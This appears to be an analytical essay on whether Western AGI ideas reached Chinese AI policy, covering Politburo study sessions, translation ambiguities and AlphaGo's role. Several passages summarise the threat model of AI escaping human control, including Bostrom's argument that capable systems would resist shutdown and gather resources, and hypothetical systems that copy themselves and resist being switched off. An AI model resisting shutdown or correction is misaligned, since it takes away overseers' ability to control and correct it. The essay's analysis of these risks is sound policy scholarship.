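# Western AGI Ideas in Chinese AI Planning and Strategic Writing

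## The Western ideas and the Chinese documents

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) in 2017, and the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party held formal study meetings on the technology in 2018 and 2025. During the same years, three ideas about AI's future spread among researchers, companies and officials in the United States and Britain: that machines might soon equal people at almost any intellectual work, that they might then escape human control, and that the country that built them first might dominate the rest. Analysts dispute how far these ideas reached Chinese planning and whether they changed it. The Party makes most decisions in private, and its leaders had their own reasons to want AI: economic growth, independence from foreign technology, and the Party's hold on power.

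### The warning and the race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and other researchers popularized the term in the 2000s. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the word to a wide audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

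An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability as AI improves AI. The British statistician I. J. Good argued for the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would fall far behind. For this to turn out well, Good wrote, the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

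Loss of control is the risk that an AI system acts outside effective human oversight and people cannot correct it. Bostrom's book made the influential case that a capable system with almost any goal has some reason to resist being switched off and to gather resources, since both help with the goal. Forethought's more recent *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* restates the danger that advanced AI could overpower humanity, and lists a sep­arate danger that the people who control superintelligence could take over.

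Replacing those people with a foreign government gives something close to the race idea, the belief that the first state to build AGI gains a decisive advantage, so states must hurry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how three propositions caught on in American policy circles after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would keep a lasting lead. The race idea needs all three. If AGI is decades away, there is no hurry; if it comes gradually, a rival some months behind can catch up; and if the lead does not last, second place is tolerable. The best-known version of the idea is the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to see AGI's importance and called for a trillion-dollar American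 build-out of computing and energy.

The warning that people could lose control of AGI and the idea of a race between states to build it share little beyond the premise that AGI is possible and enormously powerful. A government could accept only the warning and restrain its laboratories or seek a treaty, or accept only the race and spend as fast as possible. It could also hold both views, as some Americans do. According to Transformer, the founders of the AI company Anthropic left OpenAI alarmed at the pace of progress there, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued for tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Or a government could hold neither view and treat AI like electricity, as a technology to spread through the economy. A Chinese text about loss of control is therefore not evidence of belief in the race, or vice versa.

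### Why the publicity might matter

In 2011 Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" for the danger that drawing attention to a powerful idea raises the risk from it, even when the idea is no secret. For AGI, the worry is that Western experts and officials will announce that it will decide the balance of power. Chinese leaders, who had thought of AI as an industrial technology, would then conclude that the Americans must know something and start a crash programme, and the Americans would see the programme and speed up. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk quoted in Transformer, calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The fear of a Chinese programme dates back to at least 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official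 later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Publicity about AGI could also encourage caution, because it spreads the warnings along with the talk of power. A leader who hears from foreign scientists that AGI might escape control may ask for safety tests or for talks with Washington. But the talk of power can make the warnings harder to act on. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. That is only one remark, but it is plausible that few officials want to propose restraint while the other side is declaring a race.

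A third possibility is that the publicity did neither. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. They also credited Beijing with real steps on AI safety, but did not show that Western warnings led to them. Their article is not independent of the *Transformer* article, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

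Timing alone cannot show which account is right. A Chinese programme to make advanced chips might follow an American essay about AGI by six months without being influenced by it, since American export controls give Beijing reason enough. The answer still matters in practice, because people who fear a race should choose their words carefully if talk of AGI's strategic importance pushes rivals to race. If it doesn't, their silence would deprive the public of a debate without making a race less likely.

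### Which Chinese texts carry weight

The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) relays a rule from Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, that a comment's authority depends on its issuer's place in the hierarchy. The report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, ranks highest. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese documents, calls this report arguably the most authoritative text in the system. The sources that discuss AI in any detail rank lower.

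| Source, from most to least weight | What it can show about policy | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' remarks and readouts (official summaries) of Politburo meetings | The line that officials below must follow | Broad wording, with no budgets or deadlines |
| State Council plans | Goals, and which ministries must pursue them | A listed task may never receive money |
| Regulators' frameworks | Which risks officials recognise and what they ask of companies | Some are voluntary, and enforcement varies |
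| Local measures | Where subsidies and computing power go | They may reflect a city's guess at Beijing's wishes |
| Party journals | How the Party explains and extends its line | Weight depends heavily on the author |
| State media | What the Party wants the public to hear | Commercial titles look more official than they are |
| Think tanks | Which foreign ideas advisers have read | No proof that a leader agrees |
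| Company statements | What founders want, or want investors to believe | Not policy at all |

A document's rank does not always match its practical effect. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the Party's theoretical journal, many of its authors are provincial or ministerial leaders, and CSIS rates it a highly authoritative guide to the official position. City subsidy rules rank lower, but they direct money, so they are better evidence of whether an idea changed policy. A speech by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, keeps its own rank when *Qiushi* prints it, but the rank of an essay by someone else is harder to judge. When the journal published a warning in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, noted that some might read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy.

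Newspaper articles also vary in authority. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the paper and therefore the Party's Central Committee. Commentaries under collective pen names rank lower, and articles signed by individual scholars rank lower still. Foreign reporters like the belligerent *Global Times*, but Miller thinks nothing in it is authoritative in any meaningful sense, according to The China Project. Its articles still give some indication of how far public argument may go.

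With regulators, the gap is between the written rules and how they are enforced. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail in China, cites a 2025 finding that the two leading AI regulators enforce their rules in campaigns, and that this enforcement is "selective and uneven". A framework that names a risk is therefore good evidence that officials recognise it, but weak evidence that any company changed its behaviour.

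Think tanks pose the opposite difficulty, because their most important writing is not public. Yang and Jia (2023) describe *neican* ("internal reference") reports, which officials, senior journalists and academics write only for the highest leaders, bypassing the normal bureaucratic channels. An institute's published article on Aschenbrenner's essay would prove that somebody in Beijing had read it, but the leadership could know of the essay even if no such article existed.

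Repetition can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* points out that after Xi called for emergency preparedness on AI, the State Council, a national standards committee and prominent academics all took up the theme. The later statements show that his instruction spread, so the four together are not separate signs that Chinese officials had reached the same conclusion.

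### How a study session works

The Politburo, the body of about two dozen senior leaders at the top of the Party, has held regular study sessions since December 2002. Each session is built around a lecture, usually by an expert, and closing remarks by the general secretary. These sessions are among the very few occasions when Xi's own views on AI become public, so how the Party prepares them matters.

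A topic for a Politburo study session can come from a Politburo member, who proposes something from their own policy area, or from one of the Party's central offices and commissions. Hart (2021) judges in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* that Xi probably gives the final approval. A ministry then assembles a team of researchers and picks a lecturer, whom the Party's General Office must accept. Sometimes several teams write competing lectures and the best text is chosen. Lu (2007) reports in *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* that the team usually has about three months and that the General Office and the Central Policy Research Office both check the final text. The lecturer then gives two or three full rehearsals, and officials correct even the volume and pace.

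Former lecturers confirm that they had little room to express their own views. Zhang Baijia, a Party historian, said in *Where 'top student' has a new meaning* (Wu, Jiang and Li, 2011) that the notes went through at least three or four drafts and did not mainly reflect personal opinion. Jia Kang, an economist at a finance ministry institute, said that lecturers could not go beyond the approved notes.

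The session lasts about two hours. According to Gore (2020), in *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions*, the standard format is 80 minutes of lecture, 30 of questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes a readout with the topic, the lecturer's name and a summary of the leader's remarks, but does not release the lecture or the discussion. Saunders (2007), in *The Chinese Politburo Hits the Books*, noticed that the readouts appeared within a day and inferred that the leader's remarks were probably ready beforehand. The Party may publish the full text of the remarks much later, if at all. It published Xi's remarks at a November 2015 session on Marxist economics in August 2020.

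Sessions are therefore better suited to announcing existing ideas than to introducing new ones. Lu cites General Office staff who told Chinese reporters that the sessions did far more to help carry out policy than to improve decisions. Ministries study the leader's remarks afterwards and build on them. Hart gives the example of two agencies whose June 2021 guidance on blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, cited Xi's speech at an October 2019 session. Gore thinks sessions have been used more for signalling under Xi, who brought in more officials as lecturers and sometimes held sessions without a lecturer.

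Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) gives the sessions broader aims, including gathering expert input and refining the leadership's thinking. Some accounts fit this view. Zhou Dadi, who lectured on energy in 2005, believed the talk laid a foundation for later policy, and in 2006 China adopted its first binding target for energy efficiency. Zhang Baijia recalled leaders openly disagreeing with the lecturers. But these accounts come from the time of Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, and even Jia Kang, who thought the lectures had some effect, called it "subtle and imperceptible".

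If a Western-sounding phrase about AI appears in a readout, Party offices had very likely approved it weeks or months earlier, and the lecturer may not have introduced it. The lecturer's earlier writings are still a clue to the leadership's preferences. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argued after the 2025 session on AI that the Party picks experts who will say what Xi expects to hear.

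### Four levels of uptake

"Influence" can mean anything from a translated article to a new budget line, so we split it into four levels: a Western idea can be noticed, named, adopted or acted on.

People in China have noticed an idea if they report on it or translate it. For example, if a Beijing institute published a Chinese summary of "Situational Awareness" and a few professors discussed it, that would show only that the idea had reached China.

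An idea counts as named once an official text uses the term for it. For example, a ministry might promise to "explore" 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the Chinese term for AGI. The phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", and the drafters may have meant only one model that can serve many factories. A real exchange in Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026) falls just short of this level. A reporter asked in September 2026 about Washington's use of "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the foreign ministry's spokesperson respected the American wording but kept to "artificial intelligence".

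Adoption means that officials use an idea in its Western sense. If a regulator's framework described AI systems that copy themselves to other computers and resist being shut down, its drafters would have adopted Bostrom's idea of loss of control, whatever term they used. This would count as adoption even if the framework imposed no obligations.

Officials have acted on an idea when money, rules or priorities changed because of it. The same regulator would be acting on the warning if it made companies test for self-copying before release and held back a model that failed. For the race idea, the equivalent might be a State Council decision to move scarce chips from industrial projects to a single AGI laboratory so that the Americans do not reach AGI first. It is hard to show that an idea caused a change. A larger chip budget that Beijing would have approved anyway for the sake of self-reliance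 does not count, even if the officials who defend it often mention AGI.

An idea doesn't have to move through these levels in order, at least not in public. A government could fund a secret AGI programme without ever publishing the term, or mention AGI in its documents for years without spending anything on it.

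## Translation problems and missing records

Whether an official Chinese text has named AGI, let alone adopted the idea, often depends on how one reads 通用人工智能, literally "general artificial intelligence". William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said in an interview with Mercy Kuo for *The Diplomat* that Pei Wang, a colleague of Ben Goertzel's, originally proposed the term as the Chinese name for AGI. By their account, Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misread the abbreviation "GAI".

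The term's origin does not show what officials mean by it now, because 通用 is also an everyday adjective for things with many uses. Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies (通用技术), and an article on Xi's AI statements, reposted by the website Laoyaoba, puts AI as a whole in that class. 通用人工智能 can likewise mean AI that does many jobs instead of one. Yan Hongxiu separated the two senses in a 2024 essay on the character 通, writing that it may mark either a contrast with specialized AI or a likeness to human intelligence.

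### Two readings of one term

Hannas and Chang think the ambiguity makes little difference. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and finds that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a review of generative AI, does this in its abstract. Hannas and Chang conclude that both countries are talking about "the same endgame".

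In *Does China care about AGI?*, by contrast, Kyle Chan (2026) writes that few official texts use the term 通用人工智能, and that those that do seem to mean "general-purpose AI". For example, Beijing's city government issued measures in 2023 to promote 通用人工智能. They support computing power, data, large models and applications, much as a plan for ordinary AI would, and do not describe a radical change in society.

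These two claims conflict less than they seem to. Hannas and Chang describe a pattern across a huge body of documents, while Chan describes a handful of government texts. When a scientist writes "AGI" in brackets, that clarifies the term in that paper, but not in a readout that somebody else drafted. Usage in China also varies. Liu Yongmou complained in 2024 that technical writers had no consistent definition of 通用人工智能. Li, Li and Zhang, in *通用AI元年已过,落地应用如何破局?*, discussed 2023 as "year one" of general AI because large models had arrived, which makes more sense if the term covers ChatGPT than if it means AGI.

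Even when a Chinese source uses the English abbreviation "AGI", it may not be about artificial general intelligence. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian examined a Chinese online library called "Way to AGI" that had drawn more than two million visitors. Among its hundreds of documents, Qian found two articles about AGI as a concept, both by the same author. Most of the rest explained how to use AI products and make money from them.

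How an analyst translates 通用人工智能 can reverse their conclusion. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes it to mean AGI throughout. Local pilots from 2020 onward, Shanghai's list of AGI subfields and Xi's call to seize the initiative in AI then look like steps towards AGI as a "sovereign capability". If the term means "general-purpose AI", the local documents describe cities that subsidize large models because they are useful. On Johnson's reading, officials have adopted a Western concept and begun to act on it, while on Chan's they have only named it, and the same spending is ordinary industrial policy. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke took care to specify which meaning they had in mind when they doubted that China's leaders want AGI "as it is commonly defined".

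Either side could quote the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying of Tongji University, who wrote that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI". Lu's essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Yet the 2017 plan, a Politburo readout of April 2023 and the 15th Five-Year Plan all contain the term 通用人工智能. Lu discusses the 2017 plan, so the most likely explanation is that Lu does not equate this term with the AGI that Americans talk about, which would support Chan. But the same essay describes China as following its own application-led pathway "toward AGI".

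### The 2023 People's Daily article

The most important text for both camps to explain is a 2023 *People's Daily* article, 重视通用人工智能发展 ("Focusing on General AI Development"). It came out a couple of months after the April readout, the first from the Politburo to use the term 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about whether China is racing to AGI. The Skeptic treats the article as an official clarification, since Party media often explain a new line after the leaders announce it. Chan accepts this account.

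The article begins by dividing AI into two kinds, 专用 (specialized) and 通用 (general). Specialized AI uses a particular set of algorithms and can complete only specific tasks. This supports Chan, because the article contrasts "general" with "single-task" rather than with "less than human". The article then gives a modest example, a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has done before to new tasks. This is close to describing the large models already on sale in 2023. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the article also put general AI in its "early stages", which suggests a technology that already existed.

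But the article also calls general AI 强人工智能, "strong AI", and says it can generalize as people do. It describes this ability with two idioms that Chinese teachers apply to bright pupils, 举一反三 (to learn one thing and infer three more) and 触类旁通 (to understand related things by analogy). MBAlib's *通用人工智能(Artificial General Intelligence, AGI)*, an entry in a Chinese reference wiki, gives "strong AI" as another name for AGI, which it defines as machine intelligence able to perform any intellectual task that people can. "Strong AI" is not a usual name for software with many functions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, put "AGI" in brackets after 强人工智能 and warned that it might endanger humanity, partly because people might not be able to control a machine's autonomous consciousness. One of their co-authors, Gao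 Wen, had briefed Xi on AI. Chinese scientists had therefore already used the label in something close to its full Western sense.

A second newspaper's definition also suggests that the term means more than a general-purpose tool. Heide notes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that the state-run *Economic Daily* quoted the Politburo statement and defined the term as AI with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn. A factory manager would not need a general-purpose tool to have autonomy or creativity.

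Chan's translation, "general AI", suits the article better than "AGI" or "general-purpose AI", because the article's definition describes a humanlike way of learning but sets no threshold, such as matching people at most tasks. Judging by this passage, the writer had adopted part of the concept of AGI, without the warning or the idea of a race. But the passage may not show what the Politburo meant. ChinaTalk calls the article an op-ed, which would rank well below an editorial, and the claim that it clarified the leaders' meaning is inferred from the Party's habits. Perhaps the leaders had no single meaning in mind, and it suited them to use a term that engineers and industrial planners could each read in their own way.

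### Safety, security and loss of control

The word 安全 (*anquan*) creates a similar problem for the warning about AI. It means both "safety" (protection from accidents) and "security" (protection from enemies), and Chinese officials also use it for the protection of Party rule. Translators into English have to choose. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, the English text of a 2024 framework from a national standards committee, has "AI safety risks" in one passage and the heading "Safety and security risks" soon after. Its first principle, as reproduced in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2025), calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase from Xi's foreign policy. China Daily's report on the framework's second version used "AI security risks". Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, avoid the choice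 by writing "SS", for safety and security, throughout.

The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", so an instruction to strengthen AI 安全 could concern machines that copy themselves, chatbots that repeat forbidden political claims, or foreign chips with back doors. Heide quotes Xi in 2023 as wanting better "AI safety governance", while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say a 2024 Party resolution proposed an "AI security oversight system". Both phrases translate 安全. If a list of hazards follows the word, that list is the best guide to its meaning.

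American and Chinese experts have tried to agree on some of these meanings. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and national security. Brookings (2025) reports that the participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions and so could not be sure of each other's views. Each side then published its own glossary in August 2024. At a round in Munich in February 2025, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and exchanged definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

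Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the entry for "loss of control" (失控) in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li reported that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI and proposed one: either a system fails to pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) similarly centers its definition on people's inability to direct or oversee a system, and lists deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the causes.

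But Li's entry also applies 失控 to terrorists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because the authorities have lost control of the knowledge. The American definition leaves this case out, and Bostrom would call it misuse by people, which is different from a machine escaping human control. So the use of 失控 in a Chinese regulation does not prove that its drafters had taken up Bostrom's warning. The same caution applies to 智能爆发, a phrase from 2026 whose translation as "intelligence explosion" is disputed.

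The American glossary defines "existential risk" broadly, as a risk of permanently harming at least a fifth of the world's population or making half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. It has no entry for AGI or superintelligence. The omission may mean little because the glossary covers military affairs, but it leaves AGI, the most disputed term in this field, without an agreed pair of definitions.

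### What goes unpublished and untranslated

Better translation would not make up for missing documents. For the Politburo's session on AI in April 2025, the public has little more than the readout, which CSET translated as *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). China's legislature has been more open. Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist, lectured its standing committee on AI in 2018, and the published text is available in English as Tan (2018), *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. Readers can therefore check which foreign ideas Tan presented to the legislators, but people outside the system cannot do the same for the Politburo's 2018 lecture on AI.

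The State Council publishes its plans without footnotes, drafters' names or the papers that ministries exchanged during drafting. An American strategy paper that borrowed an argument from Bostrom would probably cite him. The same argument in a Chinese plan could have come from Bostrom, from a Chinese professor who had read him, or from an engineer who thought of it independently, and the published text would look the same in each case.

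Most military planning is secret, and even the public vocabulary is limited. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) relied on a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, published encyclopedias and academic work. It had to compile a definition of "intelligent weapons" from 20 years of Chinese scholars' views. It also noted that "meaningful human control", a common phrase in Western debates about autonomous weapons, was not an official Chinese military term.

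Readers who don't know Chinese depend on what other people choose to translate. Concordia AI, whose newsletter covers AI safety in China, gathered expert opinions around the American president's visit to Beijing in May 2026 and warned readers that they were not official policy. ETO's *Scout editors' picks, volume 22* contains selected technology news, from the Politburo to robot investors. Both selections are sensible, but a collection made to show Chinese thinking about AI risk will contain a lot of it and cannot show how common such thinking is. A thousand county plans for smarter greenhouses might reveal more about China's priorities than one essay on superintelligence, but few people have reason to translate them.

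Foreign scholars who read Chinese have also lost access to some sources. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many overseas libraries' access to dissertations and conference papers.

News reports can add a further slant. In three short clauses of the April 2023 readout, officials were asked to value general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks, which were not named. Jiang and Feng wrote in the *South China Morning Post* article *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* that China's leaders had gone public with their concerns about AGI. In *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, Irene and Westgarth translated the term as "general artificial intelligence" in the quotation but as "AGI" in the headline, and wrote that Chinese officials had apparently embraced AGI "wholesale".

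Later that spring, Nurmamat reported on a *People's Daily* commentary in *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* and put "artificial general intelligence" in square brackets at the start of a quotation. The commentary listed benefits in office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023) has a vice minister of science saying "general artificial intelligence" instead. A search of English translations for "AGI" will find the first official text and miss the second, although the Chinese term may be the same in both.

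### Could China be pursuing AGI in secret?

Because so many records are missing, some Americans suspect that China is hiding a crash programme. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, whose author has attended many dialogues between Chinese and Western experts, traces this suspicion to an "information vacuum". Americans discuss AGI almost daily, but Chinese officials say little about it in public, so the Americans fill the gap with guesses that sometimes include a Chinese Manhattan Project. The theory is difficult to refute because a well-hidden programme would leave the same public record as no programme.

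Chan addresses this by looking for things that a sprint to AGI would require and that Beijing could not easily hide. In February 2026 the evidence on all of them pointed against a sprint. Beijing was limiting imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, whereas a government in a hurry would have let companies import as many as they could get. There was no sign that Beijing was taking over data centres from Alibaba or Tencent to gather computing power in one place, as a sprint would require. It was also promoting open-source AI, and the leading laboratories were still releasing open versions of their most powerful models, although a sprinting government would have wanted to keep the best models secret.

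The point about computing power is the most persuasive, because of the quantities involved. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, spread over many small and often underused clusters. An American-style cluster of 100,000 chips would have taken up to a tenth of that supply, and suppliers and rival buyers would probably have noticed. The state's open efforts were much smaller. When the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, the projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 processors by 2025.

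Chan also argues that officials who wanted to hide an interest in AGI would not let so many people advertise it. For example, the 2026 brochure of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the running title "Towards general artificial intelligence" (迈向通用人工智能) and describes how Song-Chun Zhu returned from the United States in 2020 to found the institute. The institute now shares a national key laboratory for general AI with Peking University and runs a training scheme with the education ministry's support. CSET's researchers, who take China's pursuit of AGI very seriously, also found their evidence in public sources. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, published by CSET, draws on scientists' statements, published research and government announcements.

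But openness about some research does not rule out secrecy about the rest, and CSET's work points to a gap in Chan's test. Chan looks for what an American laboratory would need, above all an enormous number of chips. According to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, China's top state-funded institutes are also exploring approaches in which AI learns by acting in real environments. Zhu's best-known creation, Tong Tong, is a simulated child who started with toys in one small room and now does household chores. If a method like this worked, a serious programme might need far fewer chips, and the lack of giant clusters would be weaker evidence of China's intentions.

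A later article in The Wire China, prompted by the strength of new Chinese models, criticises analysts more broadly for taking Beijing's emphasis on deploying AI as a sign that China did not care about AGI. The criticism is fair where analysts infer the laboratories' aims from the government's. But it is not evidence of a hidden state programme, since the companies that make these models announce both the models and their ambitions. A small classified project is quite possible, as it would be in any large country. A hidden national effort on the scale implied by the idea of a race looked unlikely in early 2026, and Chan's indicators would have to change before it became likely.

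### What silence can show

The readout of the Politburo's 2025 session on AI did not mention AGI or superintelligence, but as Helen Toner of CSET pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum*, it did not mention generative AI or large language models either. The Politburo knew about large language models by then, since Xi had met the founder of DeepSeek, which makes them, two months earlier. A term's absence from a readout therefore cannot show that the leaders are unaware of the concept or consider it unimportant.

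If no plan or readout sets AGI as a national goal, China is probably not mobilizing its provinces to reach it, because a campaign that involves thousands of officials needs a slogan they can all repeat. The omission would be much weaker evidence about what Xi believes, and almost no evidence about whether China has an AGI project with a few hundred staff.

If researchers suddenly stopped publishing, that would be stronger evidence of secret work than a long silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. The equivalent today would be if China's leading laboratories stopped releasing models and papers and their founders stopped talking about AGI.

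Historians would need the internal papers behind the published texts to trace an idea to its source. Successive drafts of a plan would show when a phrase was added, which could rule out an American essay published later as its source. The lecture notes for a study session, with the General Office's corrections, would show whether the lecturer or officials introduced an idea. *Neican* reports could prove that the leaders had received a summary of Bostrom or Aschenbrenner, though not that they agreed with it. Proving that an idea changed policy would require something like a budget memo explaining a decision, ideally with the alternatives officials rejected. Until such papers become available, the best substitutes are interviews with former lecturers and drafters, and borrowings too peculiar to be coincidence, such as a Western author's unusual example or a mistake copied from a translation.

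## AlphaGo and the 2017 national AI plan

Western ideas about AGI began reaching China about a decade before the State Council published its national AI plan in July 2017. A few foreign researchers introduced them, and translated books followed. By early 2015, planners could read about superintelligence in Chinese.

### AGI in China before AlphaGo

Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, moved to Wuhan University in 2006 and later ran an artificial brain laboratory at Xiamen University until he retired in 2010. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build godlike machines and the two camps would fight a war that killed billions. Ben Goertzel also worked with the Xiamen group, and he and de Garis held a summer school on AGI there in 2009. The field's annual conference met at Peking University in 2013, and Pei Wang co-edited its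 proceedings. These were small meetings of specialists, and most AI researchers in any country still regarded AGI as a fringe subject.

The books reached a wider public. China Machine Press published Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* as 奇点临近 in 2011. Kurzweil, an American inventor, expects machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and welcomes the prospect. CITIC Press, part of a large state-owned conglomerate, published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as 超级智能 in early 2015, about half a year after the English original. By then, Chinese readers had access to de Garis's prediction of war, Kurzweil's optimism and Bostrom's concerns about control.

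Some influential people encountered these ideas. In February 2015, a translator posted a Chinese version of Tim Urban's long essay on superintelligence, which draws heavily on Kurzweil and Bostrom, on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and it became very popular there. The next month, Bill Gates recommended Bostrom's book at the Boao Forum, a conference of politicians and executives in southern China, while sharing a stage with Elon Musk and Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu. Baidu's chief scientist, Andrew Ng, compared the fear of evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

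People in China had noticed the warning before AlphaGo, and China's leading AI company had heard it from one of the richest men in the world. But nobody has shown that any drafter of the 2017 plan had read Bostrom or Kurzweil.

### The "Sputnik moment"

AlphaGo might have drawn the Chinese government's attention to Western ideas about AGI that were already in bookshops. DeepMind, the Google-owned London company that built it, was openly pursuing AGI, and its co-founder Shane Legg had helped popularize the term. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master of the board game Go, 4–1 in Seoul. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, near Shanghai. People have played Go in China for thousands of years, and the government blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat.

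Many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The phrase goes back to a New York Times article by Paul Mozur, published on 20 July 2017, the day the State Council released its plan. The trade site AI Business reprinted the article as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Two unnamed professors who had consulted with the government on AI told Mozur that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on politicians in China. Mozur wrote, without quoting them directly, that they described the defeat as "a sort of Sputnik moment" that opened the way for new money, so it is unclear whether the comparison was theirs or his.

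Other outlets soon stated the claim more firmly. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* reported, citing the Times, that the Go "debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment, and Quartz wrote that AlphaGo had propelled China's ambitions "in no small part". Two weeks later, The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) stated that the two professors had helped shape the plan, although Mozur had written only that they consulted with the government. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations added that China learned from the match that AI would decide economic and military superiority. None of these articles offered a new source for what Chinese leaders thought.

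In an extract published by the Asia Society, Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, recalled looking out over Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, during the Ke Jie match. Lee wrote that AlphaGo's victories were both a challenge and an inspiration to people there, and that they became China's Sputnik moment for AI. His account is good evidence about founders and investors, who were his colleagues and customers, but much weaker evidence about the State Council.

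The dates also cast doubt on part of Lee's story. The State Council completed its plan on 8 July 2017, six weeks after Ke Jie's last game in Wuzhen. Ministries could hardly have drafted and agreed on such a long document in that time, so the match may have helped to publicize the plan but did not cause it. Lee Sedol's defeat, 16 months before the plan, is a more likely cause.

I would give the two professors' account some weight. They had good reason to like a story in which a dramatic event brought money to their field, but they were also closer to the decision than anyone else who has spoken about it publicly. Their claim is also modest. Americans were already building satellites when Sputnik went up, and the launch made politicians care more about that work. AlphaGo could have had the same effect in Beijing without changing what Chinese scientists wanted to build or persuading anyone that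 AGI was near.

### The American reports of 2016

Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology who helped translate the plan, suggested a different trigger, telling The New York Times in February 2018 that the American plans and policies of 2016 were "seemingly the impetus" for China's national strategy. The timing fits, since the White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, nine months before the Chinese plan. The Chinese drafters also gave foreign planning as one of their reasons. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's opening pages describe the major developed countries as "intensifying the introduction of plans and strategies" for AI and trying to seize the initiative.

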